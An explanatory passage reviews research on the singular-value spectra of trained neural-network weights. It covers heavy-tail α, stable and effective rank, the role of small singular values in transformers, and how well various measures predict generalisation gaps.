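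Restoring a layer's initial weights and replacing them with new random weights have such different effects because the other layers adapted to this layer during training. The initial weights still roughly match those layers, but new random weights do not. Both sets of weights are random matrices with similar spectra, so α does not distinguish them.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found similar results in larger pretrained models when they replaced a layer's weights with new random ones, ten times per layer. The last column gives the average rank correlation between a replaced layer's α and the model's performance.

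| Model | Original accuracy | Average α | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 73.3% | 3.38 | 0.006 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 79.1% | 4.29 | −0.036 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-103 | 39.1% | 3.87 | −0.038 |
| GPT-2 Large, WikiText-103 | 43.9% | 4.01 | −0.134 |

The vision transformer tolerated many replacements that left α far outside the good range. ResNet34 was more fragile, and many of its replaced layers had a good α while the model performed no better than chance.

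The public initial weights of the language model Pythia-1B made it possible to test both kinds of replacement. Restoring the initial weights of a single layer raised its average α to between 22 and 29, depending on the type of layer, and no restored layer had an α between 2 and 6. Average accuracy dropped from 47.7 per cent to between 33 and 43 per cent.

Supporters of the theory can partly answer this by pointing out that it describes trained layers. A restored layer is untrained, so a high α identifies it correctly. The network also performs somewhat worse with a restored layer. In Pythia-1B the drop was 5 to 14 points, and even in the MNIST networks that lost less than 2 points of accuracy, test loss rose by about 0.3, a large change for such an easy task. These replacements are therefore only approximately "function-preserving". The correlations in the table also mostly compare random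 matrices with each other, and the theory is not meant to rank those.

If this answer is right, α is a rough sign of how much a layer has changed during training, but not a measure of how well the network works. No measure based only on singular values could be, because multiplying a trained weight matrix by a random orthogonal matrix scrambles the directions that the next layer receives but leaves every singular value the same, and so also α and stable rank. Neither a flat nor a steep spectrum can therefore guarantee good performance by itself. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks with frozen, nearly flat spectra, and their results show that a good α is not necessary for good performance either, at least on MNIST.

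### Why training lowers the rank of weights

Training usually makes the spectrum steeper, as the theory predicts. Nishikawa and colleagues counted the singular values in their classifiers' layers that were above the range expected of random noise. They estimated that range in two ways, and the table gives the counts from one.

| Layer | All singular values | Above the noise, MNIST | Above the noise, CIFAR-10 |
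|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, first layer | 1,024 | 51 | 226 |
| Plain network, second layer | 512 | 20 | 95 |
| AlexNet, third convolution | 576 | 42 | 85 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 11 | 10 |

In most layers, training on the harder dataset produced more large singular values. This suggests that their number depends on the task, so no single rate of decay would suit every network. The last row is an exception, perhaps because a layer close to the output only needs enough directions to separate ten classes.

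In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that training tends to minimise effective rank in image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Yunis links changes in singular values and vectors during training to grokking, memorisation and regularisation.

Weight decay should strengthen the tendency. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99995. A direction that receives no gradient keeps 5 per cent of its strength after 60,000 steps, while the gradients keep rebuilding the directions the network uses. The singular values left over from the random start therefore shrink relative to the learned ones. Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem that supports the same expectation, showing that weight decay acts as a penalty on rank in deep linear networks.

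Low rank would be a sign of good generalisation if networks needed higher rank to memorise. Training on random labels can test this, since a network can fit them only by memorising. Sanyal and colleagues found that limiting stable rank slowed the memorisation of random labels, which suggests that arbitrary labels require more directions than real ones. Arora and colleagues found that AlexNet passed on its actual inputs less strongly, relative to noise, when trained on random labels rather than real ones. This could mean that the spectrum was flatter or that the inputs did not line up with the leading singular directions.

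Norms are a less reliable guide to memorisation. *Position* tested the path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route through a network, by training ResNet-50 on clothing images and gradually corrupting more of the labels. The path norm's trend reversed when the Adam optimiser's learning rate changed from 0.01 to 0.001.

### What small singular values contain

If the small singular values were only left over from random initialisation, removing them would do no harm. Nishikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Staats and colleagues in which removing them hardly affected the accuracy of image classifiers. Nishikawa and colleagues also removed all singular values below the noise threshold from every layer of a LeNet classifier, which still reached 76.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

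Transformers behave differently. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Staats and colleagues, in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), found learned structure at both ends of the transformer spectrum, with some singular values above the bulk and others below it. Removing these directions damaged performance more than removing comparable directions from the bulk. Removing small singular values could also do more harm after fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a new task, than before it.

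The two results are compatible if the singular values that carry little information are the ones in the middle. "Small" can mean inside the bulk, where a random matrix would also have singular values, or below it, where a random matrix would have almost none. (A square matrix has no region below the bulk, because its bulk extends down to zero.)

The directions below the bulk also overlap strongly with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, which may be why they matter. Suppose one component of the input is 100 times as strong as the others. If the others pass through with a singular value of 1, a singular value of 0.01 brings the strong component down to their size. Setting that small value to zero would erase the component, and raising it to 1 would let the component dominate the output. If trained networks use small singular values in this way, deleting them or flattening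 the spectrum after training is unsafe. A network trained with a flat spectrum from the start could adapt its other layers instead.

Kallel and colleagues tested where new learning takes place by training a ResNet-18, a GPT-2 and a small network that controls a robot arm on four tasks in turn. After each task, they undid the weight changes that involved directions outside the bulk. In all three networks and at every stage, this harmed the newly learned task more than undoing changes that involved an equal number of bulk directions. For the first task, it did at least ten times as much harm. When they made the two sets of undone changes equal in size, the result still held in 11 of 12 stages.

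Learning is therefore concentrated in relatively few directions, as the heavy-tail theory and the compression argument for low stable rank both suggest. But these directions include some with the smallest singular values as well as some with the largest, and the smallest barely affect stable rank.

### Which measures predict the generalisation gap

Pretrained models differ in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the spectrum. Yiding Jiang (not the Jiang of the GAN experiments), Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) designed a more controlled comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Further runs brought the total to more than 10,000.

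The researchers trained every network to the same low training loss, and nearly all had more than 99 per cent training accuracy, so differences in fit could not explain differences in test accuracy. Before measuring the weights, they merged batch normalisation into the layer before it so that the measurements would reflect that layer's true spectrum.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" compares more than 40 measures by how well each ranks trained networks by generalisation gap. The first score, Kendall's τ, is 1 if a measure ranks every pair correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair in reverse and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The second, Ψ, averages τ over comparisons in which only one setting changes.

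| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Spectral complexity, as in the Bartlett bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The product of spectral norms predicted the generalisation gap much worse than guessing, because networks with a larger product had smaller gaps, the opposite of what the norm-based bounds suggest. Sharpness, which measures how little the weights have to change before the training error rises, was the best predictor.

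The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms is the measure closest to stable rank. Its overall score is about zero, but its τ shows a clear pattern when only one setting changes, as the next table shows. A positive τ means that a higher ratio, and so presumably slower decay, went with a larger generalisation gap.

| Setting that changes | τ |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.74 |
| Weight decay | 0.67 |
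| Batch size | 0.56 |
| Dropout | 0.35 |
| Optimiser | 0.33 |
| Width | −0.05 |
| Depth | −0.90 |

Depth is the only large exception, and it is probably weak evidence about decay, because the deeper networks in this study had smaller generalisation gaps and any quantity that accumulates over layers grows with depth. The plain parameter count scores nearly the same, −0.91. Without depth, the ratio averages 0.43, close to the 0.46 of the best sharpness measure. Among networks of equal depth that fit their training data equally well, faster decay therefore tended to accompany better generalisation. Sanyal and colleagues found the same when they deliberately lowered stable rank and compared networks at equal training accuracy.

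However, a higher learning rate might steepen the spectrum and separately improve generalisation, which would produce the same correlation. Yiding Jiang and colleagues warn about this and test for it by calculating how much information a measure adds about the generalisation gap once one or two settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratio scored almost zero and the best sharpness measure scored 0.054. But the test takes each measure's lowest score, so the opposite effect of depth could alone explain the ratio's result. When depth was known, the ratio scored 0.078 and the sharpness measure 0.142.

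Later studies found that even the better measures fail under some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures, derived from those of Yiding Jiang and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental environment. Averages such as Ψ can hide such failures. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which extends the comparison to damaged images, avoids a single correlation over all runs because large changes in architecture or settings can dominate it.

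The experiments in *Position* changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. With one optimiser, the path norm of a ResNet-50 started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily. These changes barely affected test error. The paper also proves that, in networks with normalisation layers, a suitable schedule of learning rates and weight decay can make the weights vastly larger while the network's function stays the same at every step. Measures based on ratios between singular values do not depend on the scale of the weights, but they can still change when the optimiser alters the shape of the spectrum.

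Correlations among ordinarily trained networks also cover only the spectra that ordinary training produces. In the GPT-2 model that Beneventano and colleagues trained with AdamW, one attention matrix had an effective rank of 22 out of a possible 768. Comparing many such models might show whether an effective rank of 20 is better than one of 40, but not what would happen at 500. The slow-decay hypothesis concerns values like 500, because spectrum control creates spectra that ordinary training would not. Stable rank could therefore correlate negatively with test accuracy in ordinary networks even if keeping the spectrum much flatter were beneficial, and only experiments that set the spectrum can test for that benefit.
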